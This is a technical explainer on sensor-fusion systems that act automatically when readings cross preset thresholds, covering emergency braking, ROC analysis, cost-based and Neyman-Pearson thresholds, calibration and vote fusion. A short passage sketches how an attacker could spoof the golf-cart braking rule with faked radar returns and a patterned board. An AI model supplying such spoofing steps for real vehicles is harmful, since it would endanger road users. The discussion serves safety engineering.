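# Sensor-fusion systems that act when inputs match preset parameters: setting thresholds, finding failures and guarding the action

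## What these systems are and the terms needed to judge them

Some automatic systems combine readings from several sensors and act, without waiting for a person, once the combined reading meets a condition that engineers set in advance. The combining step, called sensor fusion, turns the readings into one estimate or one decision.

A car brakes by itself when its camera and radar readings point to a collision seconds away. An airliner's flight-control computers lower the nose when the measured angle between the aircraft and the airflow gets too close to the angle at which the aircraft stalls. A chemical plant's shutdown system closes valves when enough of its pressure gauges read above a limit. An earthquake-alert network sends warnings to phones and trains when several seismometers detect the first, weaker waves of a large quake. Some weapons fire when sensor readings match a target profile,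 a stored description of what to attack.

Emergency braking is the easiest of these systems to follow from end to end, because its designs, regulations and recalls are all public. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, described it as standard on almost all light vehicles in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a notice that proposed moving the deadline for stricter performance requirements from 2029 to 2031.

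### From radar echo to brake pedal

In *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026) fitted a golf cart with a car radar, a camera and a motor that pulls the brake pedal by a chain. The design is simple enough for a reader to see every number it uses.

The software processes the radar data first. It keeps only echoes from ahead of the cart, within 25 m and above a minimum strength, and merges neighbouring echoes that move at similar speeds. A Kalman filter then tracks each object by predicting its next position and correcting the prediction with each new measurement. An object becomes a confirmed track only after it appears in three consecutive radar updates. This is a persistence requirement, the time or number of samples for which a condition must hold before the system acts. It removes most ghost echoes but adds a short delay.

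Next, the software projects the confirmed track into the camera image and draws a box around the spot. The box covers 4.3% of the frame for an object at 8 m and 1.3% at 25 m. An edge detector marks the pixels in the box where brightness changes sharply, and the share of marked pixels is the score. A score is the number a system computes from its inputs to measure how strongly they indicate the target event, here an obstacle. A motorcyclist at 8.7 m scored 0.205, and a building front in near-darkness scored 0.007.

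The system then compares the score with a threshold, the preset value that a score or measurement must cross before the system acts. On the golf cart it is 0.025, so at least 2.5% of the pixels in the box must be edges. The object must also be between 3 and 25 m away, and the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed), minus a one-second allowance, must be under 2.5 seconds. The trigger rule is the whole preset condition for action, which here combines these three conditions with the three-update requirement and the order in which the system uses radar and camera.

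The cart's speed determines which limit controls when braking may begin. At 20 km/h the cart closes on a stationary obstacle at 5.6 m/s, so the time to collision at 25 m is 4.5 seconds. This exceeds the time limit, and the rule permits braking only from about 19 m. At 30 km/h the time to collision at 25 m is 3 seconds, which is already within the time limit, so only the distance limit matters. Raising the time limit would not make the cart brake earlier at that speed.

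Once all the conditions hold, the computer sends one command and the motor pulls the pedal. Production cars usually brake in steps. *The automatic emergency braking protects against rear-end collisions*, from the supplier Bosch, describes a warning, then a short jerk of the brakes, then partial braking, and finally full braking once a collision is unavoidable. *Autonomous Emergency Braking with Sensor Fusion*, a MathWorks design example for engineers, gives each step its own threshold by comparing the time to collision with a stopping time. It defines the stopping time as speed divided by braking deceleration. For the warning, it adds the driver's reaction time.

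In this example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the other input values are invented. If the driver needs one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the warning comes when the time to collision falls below 1 + 15/5 = 4 seconds. If full automatic braking reaches 10 m/s², it starts when the time to collision falls below 15/10 = 1.5 seconds, which is 22.5 m from a stationary obstacle. The car needs only half that distance to stop, because a car that slows steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. The formula therefore leaves a generous margin, at least on a dry road. In one of the MathWorks simulations, a child walks out from behind other vehicles. The sensors first detect the child at 2.3 seconds, partial braking starts at 2.4, and the car stops at 4.1, about 2.1 m short of the child.

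An authority limit caps the strength, duration or frequency of an automated action. A fallback action is what the system does when it classifies its own data as unreliable.

### Where the readings come together

Engineers can merge sensor information at any of three points, and the choice determines where a learned model is used. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes all three options with the same three functions. G merges its inputs. E, the encoder, turns data into features, which are compact numerical descriptions of the data. H, the decoder, turns features into an output such as "vehicle, 12 m ahead". In modern systems, E and H are usually neural networks.

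Data-level fusion merges the sensors' raw readings first, and a single network then processes the merged data. This can be written as Z = H(E(G(D₁, …, Dₙ))), where the Ds are the sensors' data and Z is the result. The weak point of this method is alignment. If the radar points are slightly offset from the right pixels, or a fraction of a second late, the merged data misrepresents the scene. *RadarXFormer* (2026), a design for combining radar and camera, describes data-level fusion as highly sensitive to such errors.

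In feature-level fusion, each sensor has its own encoder, and the network merges the encoded features: Z = H(G(E(D₁), …, E(Dₙ))). Wei and colleagues call it the most widely used approach today, and *RadarXFormer* adopts it, because each encoder can suit its sensor while the network learns how the sensors complement each other. The drawback for accident investigators is that the system may never produce separate detection results for the radar and the camera.

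Decision-level fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor and merges only their decisions: Z = G(H(E(D₁)), …, H(E(Dₙ))). The merging function may be as simple as k-of-n voting, where the system acts when at least k of n sensors report the event. The result depends on the quality of the individual detectors. The method suits sensors with little power or bandwidth, since each can send a single yes or no. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) surveys this kind of system, including its use in military target detection and industrial fault diagnosis. The golf cart is closest to this level, except that its radar also determines which part of the image the camera software examines.

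A neural network at any of these levels still outputs a number, and someone has to decide how high it must be for the system to act. The condition for acting is therefore usually a preset value, even when the perception is learned. An output of 0.83 means an 83% chance of an obstacle only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies. End-to-end driving, which Wei and colleagues list as an emerging trend, is the exception to the use of preset values. A single model can turn sensor data into driving commands, and the boundary between braking and not braking may be implicit in its weights rather than set by a person.

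### Misses, false alarms and the ROC curve

Abdelkader and colleagues describe detection as a test between two hypotheses, that the event is absent and that it is present. A miss is a failure to detect an event that is present. A false alarm is a decision that the event is present when it is not. A false alarm that leads to physical action, such as braking when there is no obstacle, is also a false activation. A warning chime on an empty road is a false alarm but not a false activation, because it involves no physical action.

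The American rule for new cars, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), allows a limited amount of false braking. The false-activation test uses a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, which is harmless to drive over. The car may brake for the plate, but it must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration to what the driver's own braking would produce.

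Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a system has scored ten occasions, five with an obstacle and five without. The scores were 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.35 with an obstacle, and 0.65, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 without one.

| Threshold | Obstacles detected | Detection rate | Misses | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 3 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
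| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0 | 3 of 5 | 60% |

The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic, a name from early radar work) plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the system along the curve, while a better sensor or a better score lifts the whole curve. The area under the curve measures how well the score separates the two cases. It equals the share of obstacle/no-obstacle pairs in which the obstacle has the higher score. Here that is 22 of 25 pairs, or 0.88, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

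The golf cart's camera check has almost the same figure, 0.898. Akula and colleagues labelled 317 image patches by hand, 159 with an obstacle and 158 without. At their threshold of 0.025, the check passed 158 of the obstacles and 80 of the empty patches, a detection rate of 99.4% and a false-alarm rate of 50.6%. At 0.080, the setting with the largest gap between the two rates, it passed 130 obstacles and 24 empty patches, or 81.8% and 15.2%. They kept the lower threshold because they considered a missed obstacle much worse than a needless stop, a judgement that an ROC curve does not include.

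Dividing one rate by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed data are if the event is present than if it is absent. A pass at 0.025 has a ratio of about 2, which is weak evidence of an obstacle. A pass at 0.080 has a ratio above 5. A failure at 0.025 is much more informative because it is nearly 80 times more probable for an empty patch than for an obstacle, though that figure is based on a single miss. So although the camera's job is called "verification", at its working setting it is good at rejecting radar ghosts but poor at confirming real objects.

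### Four sources of wrong action

When a system acts wrongly or fails to act, the cause may be a badly set threshold, a faulty sensor, changed conditions or deception. These causes can look identical to the operator but need different repairs, so it helps to distinguish them early.

A badly set threshold can produce the wrong action even when every component works as designed. Akula and colleagues staged 33 tests with a real threat, and the cart braked in all of them. It also braked in all three tests where an object was beside the path and no braking was needed. They expect a higher camera threshold to reduce such false activations substantially. That seems doubtful for these three tests, because a real object beside the path also has edges. The published rule has no condition on how far to the side an object lies, and that missing threshold may be the fault. Truck drivers describe a similar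 problem. A guardrail on a curve is briefly straight ahead of the truck, and Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported that such guardrails have set off the brakes.

A faulty sensor gives wrong readings to a rule that may itself be sound. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a 2026 recall of more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks. Their radar software failed to save its settings and reverted to a default that placed the radar farther left than it really was. Slow or stationary objects in the left lane could then appear to be in the truck's own path. No part had physically broken, and the radar kept producing clean, plausible tracks. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* points out that failed aircraft sensors, too, often keep sending numbers that look legitimate. Comparing three sensors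 exposes one that drifts away from the others, but not a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition makes several sensors wrong at once. Boeing's newer software for the 737 MAX therefore also checks whether a reading makes physical sense, for example whether the vanes that measure airflow angle respond when the aircraft pitches up at takeoff.

Conditions can change while the sensors still work and the threshold stays the same. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to set a rule and the data it is applied to in use. On the golf cart, about 77% of the patches that passed the camera check by day held an obstacle, but only 27% did in the evening. Akula and colleagues attribute the drop to extra edges from street lamps and reflections, but counts worked back from their published rates suggest a different cause. The check passed 42 of 80 empty patches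 by day and 38 of 78 in the evening, which is practically the same false-alarm rate. The difference was in the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the occasions on which the system must decide. Obstacles appeared in 64% of the labelled daytime patches and 15% of the evening ones, so a larger share of the evening passes had to be wrong. The researchers chose patches partly by score, so the sample cannot rule out that lamps raised scores over the evening as a whole. A change in the readings and a change in the base rate both count as distribution shift, but only the first shows up in the ROC curve.

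Unlike the other three, deception involves an attacker. Spoofing means deliberately feeding a sensor a false signal that looks valid, such as an imitation radar echo from a car that isn't there. Cruder attacks only corrupt the reading. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, simulated these cruder attacks on five fusion algorithms, corrupting either the camera or the radar data and leaving the other untouched. Moderate blurring or distortion of the camera image severely degraded detection, even with intact radar data, because the algorithms rely heavily on the camera. Corrupted radar data did less harm.

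An attacker can also exploit the trigger rule itself. Random interference seldom produces radar returns at a consistent position and speed for three updates in a row. Someone who knows the golf cart's rule can fake exactly three such returns and place a patterned board where the camera check will detect its edges.

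## Setting the threshold from costs and base rates

To choose a point on the ROC curve, a designer needs to know how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and how often the event occurs.

### The rule with the lowest expected cost

Suppose a system has computed a score and must now act or hold back. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Acting has an expected cost of F times the probability that the event is absent, given the score. Holding back has an expected cost of M times the probability that it is present, given the score. The system should therefore act when

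M × P(present | score) > F × P(absent | score)

Both probabilities mix the evidence in the score with the base rate. Bayes' theorem separates them: the odds of the event given the score equal the likelihood ratio times the odds beforehand. Substituting this gives the cost-based rule, which is to act when

likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (P(absent) / P(present))

Equivalently, the system can act when the posterior probability, meaning the probability of the event given the score, exceeds F / (F + M). This threshold omits the base rate because the posterior probability already includes it. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a false alarm that costs four times as much as a miss, which puts the threshold at 4/5. In emergency systems a miss usually costs more than a false alarm, so the threshold falls well below one half.

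In *Distributed Detector Systems as a Problem in Optimization with Nonlinear Constraints*, Blankenbecler and Kantor (1987) worked out the rule for two sensors that report to one central decision-maker. They found that costs and base rates affect the best design only through a single number, the right-hand side of the rule above. Doubling the cost of a miss therefore has the same effect on the threshold as doubling the odds of the event. With a useless sensor, the best policy is to always act if this number is below 1 and never act if it is above 1.

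Costs should all be measured from the same baseline. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, found a cost table that broke this rule in a well-known dataset of loan applicants. The table gave a bank a cost of 0 for refusing a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases. It counted the lost profit against a different baseline. A similar mistake can occur with emergency actions if the cost of acting is counted only for false alerts, because stopping a train has a cost even when the earthquake is real. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* includes the cost of action for both correct and false alerts. The cost of a miss is then the preventable damage minus the cost of acting, and the posterior threshold simplifies to the cost of acting divided by the preventable damage.

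### A worked example with a rare event

In this invented example, the score has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 without the event and 5 with it. The event occurs once in 100,000 decisions, and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm.

The likelihood ratio at a score x is the height of one bell curve divided by the height of the other:

exp(−(x − 5)² / 2) / exp(−x² / 2) = exp(5x − 12.5)

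The likelihood ratio must exceed (1 / 1,000) × (99,999 / 1), which is about 100. Solving 5x − 12.5 = ln 100 = 4.61 gives a score threshold of 3.42. As a posterior probability, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

The score passes the threshold of 3.42 in 94% of cases with an event and 0.031% of cases without one. Over 100,000 decisions, that gives about 31 false alarms and 0.94 correct detections. About 97% of activations are therefore wrong, even though no other threshold has a lower expected cost.

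If each false alarm costs one unit, the average cost per event is 88 units: 31 from false alarms and 57 from misses (a 5.7% chance of losing 1,000). A system that never acted would lose 1,000. A designer who wanted fewer false alarms might let the system act only when the event is more likely than not, which moves the threshold to 4.80. Nearly nine activations in ten would then be correct, but the system would miss 42% of the events and the cost would rise to 422. Elkan makes the same point with credit cards, where a bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate.

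Earthquake researchers have a measure that puts this on a scale from useless to perfect. *Real-Time Seismic Intensity Measurements Prediction for Earthquake Early Warning*, a review, gives the share of preventable loss that an alert system saves as

(1 − (f + 1) / r) / (m + 1)

Here f is the number of false alerts per correct alert, m is the number of missed events per correct alert, and r is the preventable damage divided by the cost of acting. In the worked example, f is 33, m is 0.06 and r is about 1,000, so the system saves 91% of the loss. It would do more harm than good only if f were above roughly 1,000.

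All this assumes that the thirty-first false alarm costs no more than the first, which is doubtful where people are involved. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) estimated a similar base rate for attacks on a small computer network, with 20 attack records among a million log entries a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every attack. Axelsson expected security staff to stop caring about alarms well before that point. An automated action doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but people who distrust a system may switch it off, so that it misses everything. A designer who expects this should raise F and recalculate.

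The designer also has to define what counts as one decision before setting the base rate. If the example system decides once a minute, its 31 false alarms are spread over ten weeks, about one every two days. If it decides ten times a second, they all come within three hours. A designer who speeds up a system this way has to use a correspondingly lower base rate per decision, which raises the threshold.

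### Capping false alarms, or planning for the worst case

The Neyman-Pearson rule requires neither costs nor a base rate. The designer fixes the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and then takes the rule with the highest detection rate within that limit. When both score distributions are available, that rule is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio, set where the false-alarm rate equals the limit. If the designer of the example system allows one false alarm per 100,000 decisions, the threshold becomes 4.26 and detection drops from 94% to 77%. The cost rule would give the same threshold if a miss cost only about 15 times as much as a false alarm, so a designer who chooses this limit implicitly accepts that ratio, even if they would have rejected it when setting costs directly.

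The Neyman-Pearson rule is still the better choice when people can agree on a limit for false alarms but not on how to weigh them against missed events, or when nobody knows what the event will look like. In *Sensor Fusion for Intrusion Detection Under False Alarm Constraints*, Pugh, Kvam and Brewer of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States wanted to detect intruders with eight infrared sensors around a room. Each intrusion produced a different signal, so they could not compute a likelihood ratio, but they could record the empty room for days. They scored how unusual the combined signals were compared with that background. They set the threshold so that the chance of even one false alarm in a year would be 0.001, and accepted a somewhat lower chance of detecting an intruder.

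To meet that demand, the false-alarm rate per decision must be about 4 in 100 billion, because the system decides every 1.28 seconds, or about 25 million times a year. A few days of recordings are too short to measure a rate that low, so Pugh and colleagues extrapolated from a standard distribution fitted to the data. The threshold is only as good as that fit in the extreme tail. Their printed formula also mistakenly sets the chance of a year *without* false alarms at 0.001, which would produce about seven false alarms a year.

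Even a modest limit is easy to break by accident. The obvious method is to collect scores recorded without the event and put the threshold where 5% of them exceed it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this 1,000 times, and in about half of the runs the true false-alarm rate was above 5%. The reason is that the top 5% of a sample is about as likely to start too low as too high. Their remedy is to sort n such scores, which must not have been part of the training data, and use the k-th smallest as the threshold. The rank k is the smallest one for which

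Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j) ≤ δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n, α is the limit, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With 500 scores and both values at 5%, this leaves 16 scores above the threshold, where the obvious method leaves 25. With fewer than 59 scores, no threshold from the sample is good enough. The method works with any score that rises with the probability of the event, whether or not it is itself a probability.

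A recent extension, *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), controls both error rates by setting two thresholds and leaving the scores between them undecided. It also needs no estimate of the base rate. The method suits a system that can wait for another reading or issue a warning first. A car 10 m from an obstacle can do neither, so its designer must decide in advance whether it should brake when the score is undecided.

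The minimax rule uses the costs but not the base rate. It chooses the threshold with the lowest expected cost under the worst possible base rate. Typically this is where F times the false-alarm rate equals M times the miss rate, because the expected cost is then the same for every base rate. In the example, the two products are equal at a score of 1.28, where the false-alarm rate is 10% and the miss rate is 0.01%. The system would raise 10,000 false alarms per 100,000 decisions, and its expected cost would be more than 100 times that of the original threshold.

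The reason is that the minimax rule is the cost rule for the least favourable base rate, a classical result that *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) restates. Here that base rate is about 31%, which is far too high for an event known to be rare. A designer who knows a range for the base rate should use the least favourable value within it. If the range is one in a million to one in 10,000, that value is one in 10,000, and the threshold is 2.96.

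Minimax over all base rates makes sense mainly when an opponent decides how often the event happens. An opponent may also decide what the event looks like. In *A Minimax Approach to Sensor Fusion for Intrusion Detection*, Pugh (2015) fixed the probability of an intrusion at one in 10 million and let an imagined opponent choose any distribution of the intruder's scores that had a given average.

### Why the score must be calibrated first

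Satellite operators use the posterior version of the rule directly. SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that its Starlink satellites manoeuvre when the probability of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the industry standard is 1 in 10,000. If the cost rule were the only basis for these thresholds, they would imply that a collision is about 3.3 million times as bad as a needless manoeuvre for SpaceX, and 10,000 times as bad for the rest of the industry. SpaceX also uses distance criteria, and its satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres in six months. According to the German Aerospace Center (DLR) page *Collision avoidance*, many other organisations leave the decision to analysts who are on call around the clock.

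A threshold of 3 in 10 million is only meaningful if the stated probabilities are right. SpaceX complains that some operators publish unrealistically small uncertainties for their satellites' paths, which can make a dangerous pass look safe because the predicted positions no longer overlap. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an international association for space safety, argues in the Space.com article *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* that unpredictable air drag makes the probabilities highly inaccurate and that satellites are often "dodging ghosts". Drag is a real problem, but needless manoeuvres are little evidence of inaccurate probabilities, because at so low a threshold nearly all manoeuvres would be needless even if every probability were perfect.

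The same weakness is less visible in neural networks, whose training does not guarantee calibrated probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost-based threshold cannot guarantee error rates if the probabilities are overconfident.

A reliability diagram shows how predicted probabilities differ from observed frequencies. The designer sorts predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots how often the event occurred in each bin against the average prediction. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example using rain forecasts published in 1920. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were too low and their point lies above the diagonal. An overconfident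 model's high predictions fall below the diagonal and its low predictions fall above it.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used such diagrams to show that the image classifiers of the time were mostly overconfident. It summarised each diagram in one number, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Temperature scaling, a correction with a single parameter, reduced this error from 16.53% to 1.26% for one 110-layer network.

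Temperature scaling divides the logit z, the number that a network converts into a probability, by a temperature T. For a yes/no decision, the probability is then p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T)). An optimiser chooses the T that gives the highest probability to the correct labels in data that the network did not train on. A T above 1 pulls all probabilities towards one half.

Suppose a network puts the probability of an obstacle at 0.01%, which is a logit of −9.21, and the fitted T is 2. Dividing the logit by T gives −4.61, which is a corrected probability of 1%. With the 0.1% threshold from the worked example, the system would not act on the raw output but would act on the corrected one. The correction keeps the scores in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change, but a threshold of 0.1% now selects a different point on it.

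Temperature scaling can't correct a wrong base rate, because it leaves a probability of 50% at 50% whatever the temperature. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as Platt scaling without the offset. Platt scaling replaces z with az + b, and the offset b can shift all the probabilities up or down. Elkan proved that when only the base rate differs, the corrected odds are the original odds multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old ones. If a network trained on equal numbers of events and non-events gives 99.9%, the odds are 999 to 1. Where the event occurs once in 100,000 decisions, those odds shrink to about 0.01, a probability of about 1%. This is still about ten times the 0.1% threshold, so the system should act.

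The amount of correction a network needs has to be measured. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the newest image models of that time were among the best calibrated. A single temperature may also be too crude for a whole dataset. In *HoTS* (2026), on a benchmark for classifying linked Reddit posts, a single temperature reduced the calibration error from 6.93% to 2.34%, and a temperature that varied from case to case reduced it to 1.34%.

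For rare events, these averages can mislead. With ten equal bins, every probability between 0 and 10% falls into the first one. A model that predicts 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds less than one percentage point to the calibration error, but is wrong by a factor of ten where the threshold lies. The designer should use much narrower bins near the threshold. This takes a lot of data, since we would expect only about ten events in 10,000 cases with a predicted probability of 0.1%.

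### When the costs and base rates are guesses

A critic can object that the calculation rests on invented numbers. In the slides on the intruder detector, Pugh acknowledges that costs can be subjective and asks, next to the cost table, how to select its values. The chosen values cause a problem that isn't obvious from the table. It allows three answers, "no event", "uncertain" and "event", but "uncertain" never has a lower expected cost than the better of the other two, whatever the probability of an intruder.

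Every threshold, however, implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if nobody states it. On the golf cart's camera, lowering the threshold from 0.080 to the chosen 0.025 raises the detection rate for obstacles by 17.6 percentage points and the false-alarm rate on empty patches by 35.4 points. If half of all patches contain an obstacle, the lower setting is the better choice when a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, but if only 15% do, as in the evening sample, a miss must be more than eleven times as bad.

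What a designer can do is find out how much the guess matters. Drummond and Holte (2006) describe expected cost over a range of cost tables as the preferred measure in research on unequal errors. For the worked example, the range here runs from a tenth of the assumed cost ratio to ten times as much:

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Likelihood-ratio threshold | Score threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
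|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.88 | 0.005% | 13.2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.42 | 0.031% | 5.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.96 | 0.15% | 2.1% |

Each tenfold change in the cost ratio moves the score threshold by only 0.46, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the ratio. The error rates change more, false alarms by a factor of five or six and misses by a factor of two to three. If the true ratio is 1,000, a designer who guessed 100 incurs an expected cost of 137 units instead of 88, and one who guessed 10,000 incurs 174. Both are far better than the 1,000 units lost by never acting. Misjudging the odds of the event by a given factor shifts the threshold as much as misjudging the cost ratio by the same factor.

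The system can tolerate a rough guess at the cost ratio because its sensor is good. If the mean score with the event were 2 instead of 5, the same three cost ratios would give detection rates of 0.7%, 10% and 44%. The detection rate would then depend heavily on the guess, and the money would be better spent on a second sensor than on a better estimate of the costs.

The check does not settle whether deaths and nuisance can be weighed on one scale. Sometimes a designer can compare deaths with deaths instead, because false activations can also kill, for instance when a car brakes hard in front of a truck. If one false activation in 1,000 does as much harm as a missed event, a miss is at most as bad as 1,000 false activations, even if the nuisance counts for nothing. This still weighs harms to different people against each other, such as the pedestrian a miss would kill and the driver behind,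 whom a needless stop would endanger. A designer who considers that unacceptable can first cap the risk to the driver behind, as in the Neyman-Pearson rule, and then use costs only to choose among the remaining thresholds.

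## Combining sensors and checking that they fail independently

If one sensor cannot give a good enough ROC curve, a designer can add more sensors. Adding two can cut false alarms more than thirtyfold and misses sevenfold, or it can achieve very little, depending on how the system combines the sensors' reports and whether their errors are independent.

### Counting votes

Suppose three sensors each detect 95% of events and raise a false alarm on 1% of occasions when there is no event. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

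The AND rule acts only when all three sensors report the event, so its detection rate is 0.95³ and its false-alarm rate 0.01³. The OR rule acts when any of them reports it, and misses an event only if all three miss it. A 2-of-3 vote lies between them. For any k-of-n vote among identical sensors, the chance that the system acts is

Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

Substituting one sensor's detection rate for p gives the system's detection rate, and substituting its false-alarm rate gives the system's false-alarm rate. The last column uses the figures from the earlier worked example, where the event occurs once in 100,000 decisions and a miss counts 1,000 times as much as a false alarm.

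| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Expected cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95% | 1% | 1,050 |
| AND | 85.7% | 0.0001% | 143 |
| 2-of-3 | 99.3% | 0.03% | 37 |
| OR | 99.99% | 2.97% | 2,970 |

Never acting would cost 1,000 per event, so here a single sensor is slightly worse than never acting, and the OR rule is much worse. The 2-of-3 vote produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed events than a single sensor.

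The likelihood ratios show when each rule is the right one. One report out of three has a ratio of 0.24, which is evidence against the event because two good sensors did not detect it. Two reports have a ratio of 456, and three have one of about 857,000. The cost rule in the example requires a ratio of 100, so two reports are enough. If a miss cost only 100 times as much as a false alarm, the required ratio would be 1,000 and the system should wait for all three reports. The OR rule would be right only if a miss cost over 400,000 times as much as a false alarm.

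Voting with two identical sensors gives no such gain. AND lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, while OR raises both. To return to a single sensor's false-alarm rate p, the system would have to toss a coin whenever exactly one sensor reports, which gives p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p. By the same calculation, the detection rate also returns to that of one sensor. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987) proved this in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* and showed that three sensors are enough for a gain.

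Their proof keeps each sensor's own threshold fixed, but a designer can change the thresholds. Take two sensors with normally distributed readings that each detect 95% of events at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the designer lowers both thresholds until each sensor raises a false alarm 22% of the time, and then requires both to report, the system still has a false-alarm rate of 5% but detects 98.9% of events. Sensors that feed an AND rule should therefore have lower thresholds than they would have alone.

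### Weighting each vote

Few real systems have identical sensors. The Chair-Varshney rule weights each report according to the reliability of its sensor.

Let sensor i have detection rate dᵢ and false-alarm rate fᵢ. A report from it is dᵢ / fᵢ times as probable with the event as without it. Its silence is (1 − dᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ) times as probable. If the sensors are independent, the likelihood ratio of the whole set of votes is the product of these terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the system should act when

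Σ (sensors that report) ln(dᵢ / fᵢ) + Σ (silent sensors) ln((1 − dᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ)) > ln t

Here t is the likelihood ratio that the cost rule or a Neyman-Pearson limit requires. When all sensors are equally reliable, every report adds the same amount and the fusion rule reduces to counting votes.

In this invented example, one strong sensor detects 99% of events with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and two weak sensors each detect 90% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A report from the strong sensor adds 6.90 and its silence subtracts 4.60. A report from a weak sensor adds 2.89 and its silence subtracts 2.25. With t = 100, the total must exceed 4.61.

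The strong sensor alone brings the total to only 2.40, because the other two have not triggered. If one weak sensor also triggers, the total is 7.54 and the system acts. The two weak sensors without the strong one reach 1.18, far too little to act. The best rule is therefore to act when the strong sensor and at least one other trigger, which gives a loss of 30 units per event. A plain 2-of-3 vote would also act on the two weak sensors alone. Most of its false alarms would come from that case, and its loss would be 271 units per event.

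If the strong sensor loses power, the formula counts its silence as strong evidence that nothing is there, and positive reports from both weak sensors are never enough to trigger the action. If the system detects the fault and leaves the dead sensor out of the sum, the two positive reports total 5.78 and the system acts. The rule therefore needs to distinguish "no event" from "no data", which a one-bit report does not allow.

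In *Statistical modeling and data fusion of automotive sensors for object detection applications*, Hurtado worked out rules of this type for a car with radar, an infrared camera and a laser radar, including cases where one sensor is faulty or dominates the others. The formula is difficult to use in practice because it takes dᵢ and fᵢ as given, while a camera's rates differ between noon and night, and the correct weights change with them.

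### What voting on decisions loses

A yes/no vote discards how strong each reading was, so a sensor just below its threshold counts the same as one that detected nothing.

Thomopoulos and colleagues compared voting with adding up raw readings for four identical sensors, each with 95% detection and 5% false alarms. A 2-of-4 vote detects 99.95% of events with a 1.4% false-alarm rate. Adding up the four raw readings and applying one threshold to the sum detects 99.98% with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. If that threshold were set to give the same 1.4% false-alarm rate as the vote, this method would miss about 6 events in a million, compared with about 480 for the vote. As a compromise, they let each sensor send one or more extra bits indicating the confidence of its decision, and report that this performs nearly as well as using the raw data.

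Voting caps the influence of any single sensor, an advantage this comparison doesn't show because all four of its sensors are working. Suppose one of them breaks and constantly gives a reading of 7, about twice the average reading during an event. That reading alone exceeds 6.18, the threshold on the sum for 0.1% false alarms, and the system now raises a false alarm in 68% of the decisions without an event. The false-alarm rate of the 2-of-4 vote also rises, since the vote now needs only one more report, but only to 14%. A designer who fuses scores can get some of the same protection by limiting how much each reading may add to the sum.

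### What learned fusion adds

A neural network that merges the sensors' features does not need to assume that they are independent or that their reliability is constant. Suppose a camera detects 95% of obstacles with 1% false alarms by day, and 60% with 10% false alarms at night. When it reports an obstacle, the likelihood ratio is 95 by day and 6 at night. A fixed weight based on the average rates, with equal numbers of day and night cases, would use a ratio of 14, much too low by day and too high at night. A network that also receives the brightness of the image can learn to change the weight. If the same reflections cause errors in two cameras, the network can learn that the second camera adds little information.

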